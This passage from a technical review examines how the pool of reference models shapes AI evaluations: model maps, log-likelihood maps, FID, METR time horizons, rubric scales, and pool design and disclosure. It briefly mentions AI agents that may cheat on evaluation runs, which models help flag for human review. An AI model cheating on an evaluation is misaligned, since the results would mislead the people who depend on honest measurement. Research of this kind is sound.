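3. The distance between models i and j is D_ij = ‖X_i − X_j‖ / √m, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.
4. Classical multidimensional scaling turns the distances into coordinates. For every pair, it calculates b_ij = −½ × (D_ij² − average of row i − average of row j + overall average), where all the averages are of squared distances.
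5. It finds the eigenvectors of the table of b values, keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The i-th entries are model i's coordinates.

For example, if two models' average answers are 3 units apart on one query and 4 on another, the distance between the models is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5. Each eigenvector gives the models' positions along one axis. The axes are perpendicular, and the models are most spread out along the first.

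The map depends on the queries, the embedder and the set of models. The queries and the embedder determine the distances. Each distance D_ij depends only on models i and j, so the other models matter only in steps 4 and 5, which set the axes. If evaluators keep every axis that the distances require, the map reproduces all the distances exactly, whichever models are on it. If they keep fewer, the differences that remain visible depend on the set of models.

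### How new models can turn an axis

Suppose the distances between four models fit exactly on a plane, but the map keeps only one axis. It keeps the horizontal axis, because the models' squared coordinates add up to 8 horizontally and only 2 vertically. Two of the models, C1 and C2, differ only vertically, so they land on the same point on the map.

| Model | True position | Coordinate with four models | Coordinate with six models |
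|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| A2 | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| B1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| B2 | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| C1 | (0, 3) | – | 3 |
| C2 | (0, −3) | – | −3 |

On the first map, B1 and B2 fall on the same point. Adding C1 and C2 raises the vertical total to 20 and turns the axis vertical. The resulting second map separates B1 from B2 but puts A1 and A2 on the same point. The original distances have not changed, and A1 and A2 are still twice as far apart as B1 and B2. Anyone who used the second map to predict benchmark scores would have to give A1 and A2 the same prediction.

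Near-copies can do this too. If the pool held five copies each of B1 and B2 instead of C1 and C2, the vertical total would be 10, still more than 8.

A second axis would solve the problem here, but real collections of models need many more. In a map of 1,018 language models, described below, it took 42 axes to capture 90 percent of the variation and 82 to capture 95 percent.

### The choice of queries and embedder

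Queries that two models answer alike can't separate them. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* with 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, half of which had been trained on questions and answers about politics and government. Ten queries about politics and government separated the two groups about as well as 50 queries on topics that none of the versions had been fine-tuned on. Llama 2 is old, but the same reasoning applies to newer models.

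The embedder matters most when there are few queries. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) used maps built with six embedders to predict models' scores on mathematics problems. With one query, the best embedder gave an average error of about 12 percentage points and the worst about 15. With 30 or more queries, all six did about equally well. Larger embedders weren't consistently better. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced the embedder with a simple code for the chosen option. The squared distance between two models is then proportional to the number of questions on which they chose different options.

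Two embedders with similar average errors may still give a model different neighbours. A similar problem appears in personality testing. In *What Reaches Expert Review?*, Brooks (2026) used five embedding set-ups to screen 32,000 questionnaire items written by language models. The set-ups broadly agreed on which items were similar, but the 40-item questionnaires selected with different set-ups shared a median of only six items. Maps of models could have the same weakness, since finding the nearest model depends on small differences in distance.

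All these maps require every model to answer the same queries, which is often impractical. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, avoid this requirement by comparing answers to similar queries as well as identical ones. They report better benchmark predictions than the baselines on two large benchmark suites. But evaluators who use this method must also decide how to measure the similarity of two queries.

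### What the mathematical guarantees cover

Models often give different answers to the same query, so a map built from a few answers only estimates the ideal map that unlimited answers would give. In *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) proved that, for fixed models and queries, the distances on the estimated map approach those on the ideal map as the number of answers per query grows.

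The extension of the result to growing sets of queries is weaker than it sounds. Its formula divides the difference between two models by m, the number of queries, instead of by √m. If the embedder's numbers stay within fixed limits, the undivided difference grows no faster than √m, so dividing by m pushes every distance towards zero as queries are added, and all the models converge on a single point.

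The 2026 analysis by Acharyya and colleagues divides by √m and limits the error for a finite number of answers. The error vanishes if the number of models grows more slowly than √(mr). In a simulation with two queries, it fell from 0.235 with 5 models to 0.149 with 25, while the number of answers per query rose from 37 to about 1,400. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The average embedded answers are bounded and rarely take extreme values.
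- The true differences between models fit exactly into d dimensions, and d stays the same as models join.
- The weakest of the d axes stands out clearly from the noise. This holds, for instance, if the models fall into a fixed number of groups with identical average answers and every group keeps growing with the pool.

Many fine-tuned versions of a few base models nearly meet the last condition, although fine-tuning usually changes the average answers at least slightly. The axis example violates the second assumption because representing the models requires two dimensions and the map keeps only one. A new kind of model can also violate this assumption if its behaviour requires an extra dimension.

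These results describe how far sampling noise moves an estimated map from the ideal map for the same models, queries and embedder. They do not show whether another pool would produce a similar map.

### Placing a new model on a frozen map

Rebuilding the map to add a new model can move all the existing ones. Evaluators can instead keep the map fixed and place the new model using its distances to the existing models, a technique statisticians call out-of-sample embedding. Trosset, Tan and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Sample Embedding with Proximity Data* that the common methods follow one of two strategies, projection or restricted reconstruction.

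Projection keeps the existing axes and ignores any difference perpendicular to them. On a map with one axis, the new model's coordinate is:

y = Σ x_i b_i / Σ x_i²

Here x_i is the coordinate of reference model i, and b_i comes from the formula in step 4, with the new model as the second member of the pair and all averages taken over the reference models. If C1 and C2 are added to the frozen map of the first four models, both land at 0, the same point as B1 and B2, although C1 and C2 are 6 units apart, farther than any two of the original models.

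Evaluators can calculate how much a projection has dropped without knowing the true positions:

dropped squared distance = average squared distance from the new model to the reference models − half the average squared distance among the reference models − squared distance of the new point from the map's centre

The average among the reference models includes each model's zero distance to itself. For C1, the calculation gives 11.5 − 2.5 − 0 = 9, which is its entire squared distance from the centre. Its coordinate of 0 therefore does not measure any of C1's difference from the pool.

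Restricted reconstruction keeps the distances between the old points but allows the axis to change. In an example from Trosset and colleagues, two old models sit at −1 and 1, and a new one lies 9 units from their midpoint in a perpendicular direction. Projection puts the new model at 0, while restricted reconstruction puts it at about 9 or −9, which fit equally well. Restricted reconstruction shows that the new model is unusual, but it also places that model closer to one old model than to the other, when it is equally far from both. Trosset and colleagues don't consider either strategy better in general. Projection is fine when the difference it drops doesn't matter for the question being asked.

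In 2024, Helm and colleagues expected out-of-sample methods to reduce quality only slightly. That is plausible for another fine-tuned version of a familiar model, but not for a model that differs from the pool in a direction the map omits.

### Predicting scores from a map

Helm and colleagues (2026) include the target's answers when building the map instead of using a frozen map. The target's answers therefore affect the axes, but its score is not used. The team fitted a regression that predicts a benchmark score from eight map coordinates, using up to 95 models. They held out a whole model family each time, so no target had a relative among the reference models. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

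| Benchmark | Guessing the pool's average score | Target's own score on 4 queries | Map with 4 queries | Target's own score on 64 queries | Map with 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | 9.3 | 19.6 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 13.1 | 17.7 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 4.9 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 23.4 | 16.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

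With four queries, the map was clearly the best of the three methods on every benchmark. With 64, its estimate in mathematics was much worse than the target's own score. The team also blended the two estimates, giving the target's own score a weight equal to the share of the benchmark it had answered. This barely helped in mathematics, where the error was still 6.1 points. The 64 queries are only 15 percent of that benchmark, so the map's estimate still had 85 percent of the weight.

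Holding out a family is a good test of family effects but a weaker test of range effects. As Helm and colleagues acknowledge, a method that copies the nearest model's score can never predict a score above the highest reference score. Their regression can, but the averages in the table cover all targets, so they don't show how large the error is for the few that are stronger than every reference model. They argue that most users evaluate weaker models or check that a modification hasn't made a model worse, which is reasonable but leaves out the models that attract the most attention.

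### Aligning coordinates from separate runs

Rotating or flipping a map changes the points' coordinates but not the distances between them. Comparing coordinates from two separately built maps therefore requires aligning the maps first. The usual method, orthogonal Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation or reflection that brings the two sets of points closest together.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained the same image classifier from three different random starting points, called seeds, and compared its features, the numbers it computes before choosing a label. They checked whether each feature dimension ranked the test images similarly across seeds, using a correlation they call per-dimension reliability. It was 0.003, so dimension 7 in one run was essentially unrelated to dimension 7 in another. After they aligned the runs on half of the images, the reliability on the other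 half was 0.813. The distances between images had a reliability of 0.823 without any alignment.

The experiment compared images across training seeds rather than models across reference pools, so its numbers don't apply to maps of models. The advice to compare distances, or to first align the coordinates using points that appear on both maps, still applies. However, alignment can't restore a dropped axis. On the six-model map above, A1 and A2 have the same coordinate, so no rotation or reflection can separate them.

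### Maps from the probabilities of fixed texts

Another kind of map doesn't need an embedder or any generated answers. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) records how probable each of 1,018 models finds the same 10,000 short texts. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each model, list the logarithm of the probability it assigns to each of the N texts.
2. Subtract the model's own average from its list.
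3. For each text, subtract the average over all models. The result is the model's coordinates, q.

The squared distance between two models, divided by 2N, approximates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose one model's log probabilities for three texts are −10, −20 and −30, and another's are −12, −20 and −34. Step 2 changes these values to 10, 0 and −10 for the first model and 10, 2 and −12 for the second. The squared distance is 0 + 4 + 4 = 8, and the estimated divergence is 8/6, or about 1.3.

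Step 3 uses the whole pool, but it shifts every model by the same amount, so it doesn't change the distances between them. Those distances still depend slightly on the pool because the study also raised the lowest 2 percent of log probabilities to a common floor, and which values fall in that 2 percent depends on all the models. The two-dimensional plots depend on the pool much more, since they reduce thousands of coordinates to two.

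The link to KL divergence assumes that all the models are close to the distribution that produced the texts, which is least likely to be true of unusual models. The ten nearest neighbours of Llama 3 8B were all within 0.33 bits per byte of text, while the nearest neighbour of CodeGemma 2B, a programming model, was 2.46 bits per byte away. Such large distances show that a model is different, but their exact size is doubtful. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applies the same coordinates to models still in training and to compressed versions of finished models.

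The original maps measured how models continue ordinary text, which isn't how most people use them. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, replaced the texts with fixed pairs of prompts and responses and mapped 552 models by the probability of each response given its prompt. They also measured how much seeing the prompt raised the log probability of the response. By this measure, the same training can look like a large improvement or a slight decline, depending on the texts chosen. Fine-tuning a SmolLM2 model on the Tulu 3 dataset raised the average gain from 78.2 to 112.4 on texts from Tulu 3, but lowered it from 50.3 to 46.5 on texts from another dataset.

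Because the texts are fixed, these maps avoid the randomness of generated answers and the quirks of an embedding model. However, evaluators need the probability a model assigns to a given text, which is unavailable for many closed models.

### Principal components of benchmark scores

Principal component analysis computes a few coordinates for each model from a table of benchmark scores, as classical scaling does from distances. It subtracts the pool's average on each benchmark and keeps the directions in which the models vary most. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two coordinates per model captured most of the variation in their table of public scores.

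Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 in mathematics, and each model's law score equals its mathematics score. A map fitted to these models has one component, general strength, which weights the two subjects equally. A new model with 80 in mathematics and 40 in law lands on the same point as the model with 60 in both, so the map doesn't show the new model's 40-point gap. If later models often have such gaps, refitting the map with them will add a component that captures them. The pool also affects distances if evaluators first divide each benchmark's scores by the pool's standard deviation, because a benchmark on which the pool's models score similarly then gets more weight per point.

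This is one reason filling in missing answers from a few common patterns did much worse on stronger targets in the comparison by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt.

### Image quality measured by another network

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), introduced in 2017, is a widely used score for image generators. Evaluators pass real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and record 2,048 features for each image. If μ is the average feature list of a set of images and Σ is the table of covariances between features, then:

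FID = ‖μ_real − μ_generated‖² + trace(Σ_real + Σ_generated − 2(Σ_real Σ_generated)^½)

The trace is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, and a lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The calculation doesn't involve other generators, so the feature network is the only model in the reference pool. Flaws that this network doesn't detect have no effect on a generator's FID.

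FID can favor an image generator that was trained using a network similar to the one FID uses. In 2023, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues described such a case with FastGAN, which was trained using a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its FID was comparable to StyleGAN2's, but people rated its images as worse. The researchers also lowered FID without improving any image, by selecting generated images whose mix of ImageNet categories matched that of the real ones.

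In the same year, Stein and colleagues found that FID did not reflect how realistic people considered images from diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise. They recommended using features from DINOv2, a network trained without category labels. This removes the direct link to ImageNet's categories, but the score still depends on a reference model. Some newer generators are trained to match DINOv2's features, a technique called REPA, so a DINOv2-based score could favour them just as FID favoured FastGAN.

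## Designing evaluations that depend less on the reference pool

Some evaluations base their scale on something no AI model determines, such as how long a task takes people, instead of replacing one reference model with another.

### Human working time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long people need for it. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI agents, uses mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks:

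1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. A task's human time, t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very long times less weight than an ordinary average.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from t. The agent's 50 percent time horizon, h, is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

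The curve has the form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β (beta) determines how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

METR fits each agent's curve separately, so a new model's results don't change an older model's horizon. Models still influence which tasks are in the suite. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks, so what METR adds next depends partly on which tasks current models can already complete. Models also help flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, but human reviewers make the final decision.

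The time a task takes people also explains only part of how difficult it is for AI agents. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Two agents with the same horizon could therefore succeed on different tasks, and the choice of tasks could favour either one.

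The longest time horizons are the least reliable. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. If all the estimates were twice the true times, horizons in that range would be nearly twice as long as they should be. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' horizons by less. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

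A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, argues that agents should be compared with people's own success rates rather than held to a fixed success rate for tasks of every length. That is a reasonable aim, but METR gives people's rates little weight because its participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. People who give up also affect the time horizons. METR averages only successful times, so if slower workers quit, a task looks shorter than it is.

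### Answers that a program can check

When a program can check the answers, an evaluation doesn't need a judge model, so no judge can favour models related to it. Other models can still affect which questions are in the test. BigCodeBench marks solutions by running tests on the code, yet the vote of a model on the panel lowered that model's own score.

Checkable tasks are also a biased sample of real work. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A benchmark of checkable tasks can be fair to every model family and still overstate how useful they all are.

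### Rubrics for what a task demands

Another approach is to describe what each question requires before any model answers it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) introduces 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5 or above, with three example questions per level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l, or about one in 100 at level 3.

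GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a demand is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions on which no other demand has a higher level. The calculation doesn't use other models' answers. On natural science, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, the model's accuracy would fall below 40 percent, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3.

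Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings by rating 50 questions per demand themselves, with three people rating each question. They discussed large disagreements and settled smaller ones by majority vote. Average agreement between this consensus and GPT-4o was 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and values above 0.7 usually count as good. The index compares disagreement with that of raters who choose levels uniformly at random, which is an easy standard to beat. Two raters who each picked randomly between levels 3 and 4 would score above 0.9. The researchers reduced this problem by including at least three questions from every level, but a correlation for each demand would be more informative.

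They then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using the question ratings and that model's record of successes and failures. Each predictor estimates how likely its model is to answer new questions correctly, so a newly released model must first answer a set of rated questions. They evaluated the predictors using AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model solved than to one it failed, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

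In the supplement to its journal version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the results depend on GPT-4o by having two other models apply the rubrics.

| Model applying the rubrics | Agreement with people | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
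| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |

DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well as GPT-4o, which is good evidence that the predictions don't rely on one company's model. The small Llama model did somewhat worse. The advantage over simpler methods was smaller on less familiar questions. A predictor that used only GPT-4o's answer to "how difficult is this question?" scored about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks, so the 18 rubrics added 0.11 on new tasks but only 0.05 on new benchmarks. Predictions about reasoning models lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71.

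GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so it might both misrate a question it misunderstood and answer it wrongly. Zhou and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.06 between GPT-4o's disagreements with people and its failures, and concluded that the two had little or no association. But the correlations for single demands ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. With about 50 questions per demand, we'd expect about one of the 18 correlations to be beyond ±0.28 by chance, and five were. Some were positive and others negative, so there is no sign of a general bias, but the ratings for individual demands may be less independent than the average suggests.

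The choice of questions also depended on models. The team included only benchmarks on which models at GPT-4's level scored below 75 percent, and removed questions that GPT-4o rated as inaccurate, subjective or ambiguous. A researcher checked 50 questions whose answer keys GPT-4o had rated as surely wrong, and agreed with GPT-4o on 32 percent and was uncertain about 62 percent. There may also be a range effect, because the set has few good questions at level 5 or above. Ability estimates above 5 are extrapolated, and many current models are much stronger than the ones tested.

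### Freezing, rolling or linking the pool

Most benchmarks will still need a reference pool for some purpose, so builders have to decide whether and when to update it as its models age. They can keep the same models and item difficulties for every target (a frozen pool) or regularly replace old models and estimate everything again (a rolling pool). They can also freeze the pool between announced dates and link each version to the next through shared models and items.

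The costs in this table are for an invented benchmark with 1,000 items and 12 reference models. The benchmark replaces 200 items and four models a year. The frozen version keeps its original items.

| Design | Comparability over time | Coverage of new models | Extra reference answers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | High, unless items leak | Gets worse as targets outgrow the pool | 0 |
| Rolling | Old scores can change with every update | Good | 5,600 |
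| Frozen with yearly links | High within a version, and dependent on the links between versions | Good after each link | 7,200 |

With a rolling pool, the four new models answer all 1,000 current items, and the eight remaining models answer the 200 new items. To link the old and new versions of the evaluation, the four departing models also answer the 200 new items and the four new models also answer the 200 retired items, which adds 1,600 answers. Builders can then keep the parameters of the 800 shared items fixed, as in the anchor methods described earlier.

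Each link adds its own error. If each has an independent error of 0.05 logits, the typical error after five links is about 0.11 logits. The total is 0.25 logits if all five errors go in the same direction, for instance because shared items keep leaking.

A frozen pool is enough to compare versions of one system over a few months, and a rolling pool suits ranking the models on sale today. Yearly links are the better choice for a public benchmark used to follow progress, provided the old versions remain available. The linking models should have downloadable weights, because a company can withdraw a closed model before it is tested on the new items. Builders should also save the software, since Batzner and colleagues note that the same weights can give different results with different providers or software versions.

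### Generating harder items on demand

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation keeps its nine-model panel frozen and adds items only when a target needs them. Wang and colleagues apply it to four behaviours, including refusing harmful requests and following detailed instructions:

1. The target answers items from the existing bank, chosen to be informative about its ability. The difficulties of these items stay fixed.
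2. If the bank has too few items near the target's ability, a search program combines a simple request with "skills" that make it harder, such as a length limit or a role-play scenario.
3. The target answers the new item several times. The program gives the item a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the target's pass rate. An item passed half the time earns 1, while one passed 90 percent of the time earns 0.2.
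4. The program tries successful requests and skills more often. It adds skills when items are too easy and removes them when items are too hard.
5. The old panel answers the items near 50 percent, which gives them difficulties on the existing scale. At 40 attempts per model, this takes 360 answers per item.

This avoids rebuilding the scale, but the old panel still determines how difficult each new item appears. Its answers provide little information about items far beyond its abilities.

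The search can also select items that expose a target's peculiar weaknesses rather than items that are hard in general. Suppose a target has an ability of 3 and the panel members have abilities near 0, but the target passes an item with a word limit only half the time, while the panel passes it 73 percent of the time. The panel's answers give the item a difficulty of −1, so the target's 50 percent pass rate implies an ability of −1 instead of 3. One such item among many would do little harm, but the search can select many of them because it looks for items that this target passes half the time.

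Having a few other recent models answer the new items is a better check for this error than collecting fresh answers from the target, which wouldn't correct it. None of these models should be on the panel or related to the target. If they nearly always pass an item, the item probably reflects a weakness specific to the target.

### A test for each effect

Builders can test how much a pool affects scores by removing some of its members, rebuilding the tool and scoring the same targets again. Rebuilding means repeating every step that used the pool, such as selecting items, estimating difficulties, averaging judges or fitting a map. Which members to remove depends on the effect being tested.

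| Effect | Rebuild without | Compare with rebuilding without |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | The target | One unrelated model |
| Family | The target and all its relatives | The target and the same number of unrelated models |
| Range | Every model released on or after the target's release date | The target and the same number of other models chosen at random |

Removing any models from the reference pool changes the results slightly, so a test that removes the target model and its relatives should be compared with one that removes the target and the same number of unrelated models. If removing the target and two relatives changes the target's score by two points, and removing the target and two unrelated models does the same, the relatives aren't the cause. The unrelated models should be about as strong as the relatives, since removing strong models makes a filter more lenient.

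Rebuilding an evaluation with only the models released before the target model recreates the situation of builders who had never seen the target. A later model isn't always stronger, so builders should also rebuild the evaluation without any model that is at least as strong as the target. Neither test can simulate a model that works in a way no existing model does.

Builders should report three results separately, as Li recommends:

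- Score changes are the differences in each target's score, next to the range from the comparison removals. Scores with an arbitrary zero or unit need converting to a common scale first.
- Sign changes are pairs of models that swap order, including pairs that were nearly tied.
- Established reversals are pairs in which one model is clearly ahead with the original tool and the other is clearly ahead with the rebuilt one.

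The margins of error for established reversals must account for the number of comparisons. Twelve models form 66 pairs. Even if all 12 were equally good, ordinary 95 percent margins would show a clear leader in about three of those pairs by chance.

Li's results for two coding benchmarks show why a count of sign changes should be compared with the count for random sets of tasks. SWE-bench Lite keeps 300 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, and four of 276 pairs of systems had opposite orders on the two sets. Random sets of 300 tasks typically changed the order of between one and nine pairs, so the four changes may not be due to how the tasks were selected. For SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were selected by people who checked whether they were valid, two pairs changed order, compared with up to six for random sets. Neither benchmark had an established reversal.

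Owner-disjoint scoring, as used by Zheng and Yang, prevents a participation effect but not a family effect, so the family test remains useful.

### A plan for a new benchmark

Suppose a university team wants to test how well AI agents repair faulty spreadsheets. A program can check the repaired files, so the team doesn't need a judge. A benchmark of written reports would need a judge, and also people to mark a random sample of each target's answers so the team can correct the judge's scores. A head-to-head ranking would need a rating method that copies of a model don't affect.

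1. The team decides which kinds of fault to cover, then writes 1,200 tasks. It sets aside 200 at random that no model will filter.
2. It pays three people to attempt each of 100 randomly chosen tasks. At an average of an hour per attempt, this takes 300 hours and gives a measure of difficulty from outside the pool.
3. It chooses 12 reference models, two from each of six families, and runs each one twice on all 1,200 tasks, for 28,800 runs in total.
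4. Using the first runs, it drops any of the other 1,000 tasks that more than three quarters of the pool solved. It scores the models on their second runs.
5. It saves every result, including those for dropped tasks, and carries out the three removal tests.

The removal tests need no further model runs because the team can repeat the filtering with the saved results. Suppose the pool contains F2, its only relative F1, and ten unrelated models. For the participation test, the team removes F2 and compares the result with removing each of the ten unrelated models in turn. For the family test, it removes F1 and F2 and compares the result with the ten ways of removing F2 and one unrelated model. If three other models came out on or after F2's release date, the team removes those three along with F2 and compares the result with the 165 ways of removing F2 and any three others.

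Suppose F2's score rises by 1.9 points when the team removes F1 as well as F2, while the ten comparison removals change it by between −0.4 and 0.8 points. Four of the 66 pairs change order, compared with one to five in the comparisons, and no reversal is established. The team should report a possible family effect on F2's score but no sign of an unusual effect on the ranking. Even the score change is weak evidence, because if all 11 removals were equivalent, each would have a one in 11 chance of producing the largest change. A similar pattern in the other five families would make the evidence much more convincing.

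The 200 unfiltered tasks provide another check. If F1 and F2 do worse than similar models on the filtered tasks but not on the unfiltered ones, the filter is a likely cause. With only 200 tasks, this check can reveal a large effect but would probably miss a difference of one or two points.

### What a release should disclose

Outsiders can repeat these tests only if builders publish enough about the pool. A release should include:

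- every reference model's exact version, release date and family, including known base models and training on other models' outputs
- the selection rule, its threshold and how it handled ties, with separate records of what models and human reviewers removed
- each reference model's result on every candidate item, including discarded ones
- whether the scored answers are the same ones that helped select the items
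- the exact version, prompt and settings of every judge, embedder or model that applied a rubric

Published descriptions of benchmarks are often incomplete. Li checked ten widely used benchmarks for search, recommendation and predicting links in networks. Seven left out between 20 and 99.97 percent of the cases they were meant to represent, and five had restrictions that their documentation didn't fully describe. These benchmarks mostly used fixed rules, which should be easier to document than a vote among models.

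Results on discarded items show whether a ranking applies beyond the items that were kept. If W is the share of items that builders discarded, then:

lead on all items = (1 − W) × lead on kept items + W × lead on discarded items

Suppose a filter keeps 1,000 of 5,000 candidate items, and model A leads model B by 4 points on the items kept. Because the filter discarded 80% of the candidates, B is ahead on the full set if it leads by more than 1 point on the discarded items. Checking this requires both models' results on those items.

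Two recent projects offer formats for publishing such data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes releasing each item, the test conditions, the models' responses and their scores. Its OpenEval collection has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, with 11 to 252 models per dataset. Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, records who ran an evaluation, how they accessed the model and which settings they used, with an optional file of individual answers. Accepted records can't be edited, so corrections appear alongside the original. Builders could use the format's field for additional details to record a model's role in the reference pool.

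Publishing a test's questions can spoil it, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. However, the removal tests for a filter require only a table of item numbers, model names and passes or failures. Builders could publish that table immediately, show the questions to selected auditors under an agreement, and release the questions once they are no longer in use. Until then, other researchers couldn't look for faulty questions or wrong answer keys.

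Privacy is a bigger problem for evaluations based on real users' requests, which may contain names, medical details or company secrets. Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. Here too, builders can publish the votes and model names without the conversations, but then outsiders can't test a new judge on those conversations. They can also publish the average time people took on each task without identifying individual workers.

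Publishing results costs less than some of the other measures. The spreadsheet team's 28,800 results fit in a small file, and publishing them saves other researchers from paying for the same runs. The 300 hours of human work cost far more, and repeated judging with several models would too. A team that can't afford both to publish results and to time people on the tasks should save and publish the results first, because it can do the timing later but may be unable to rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn.
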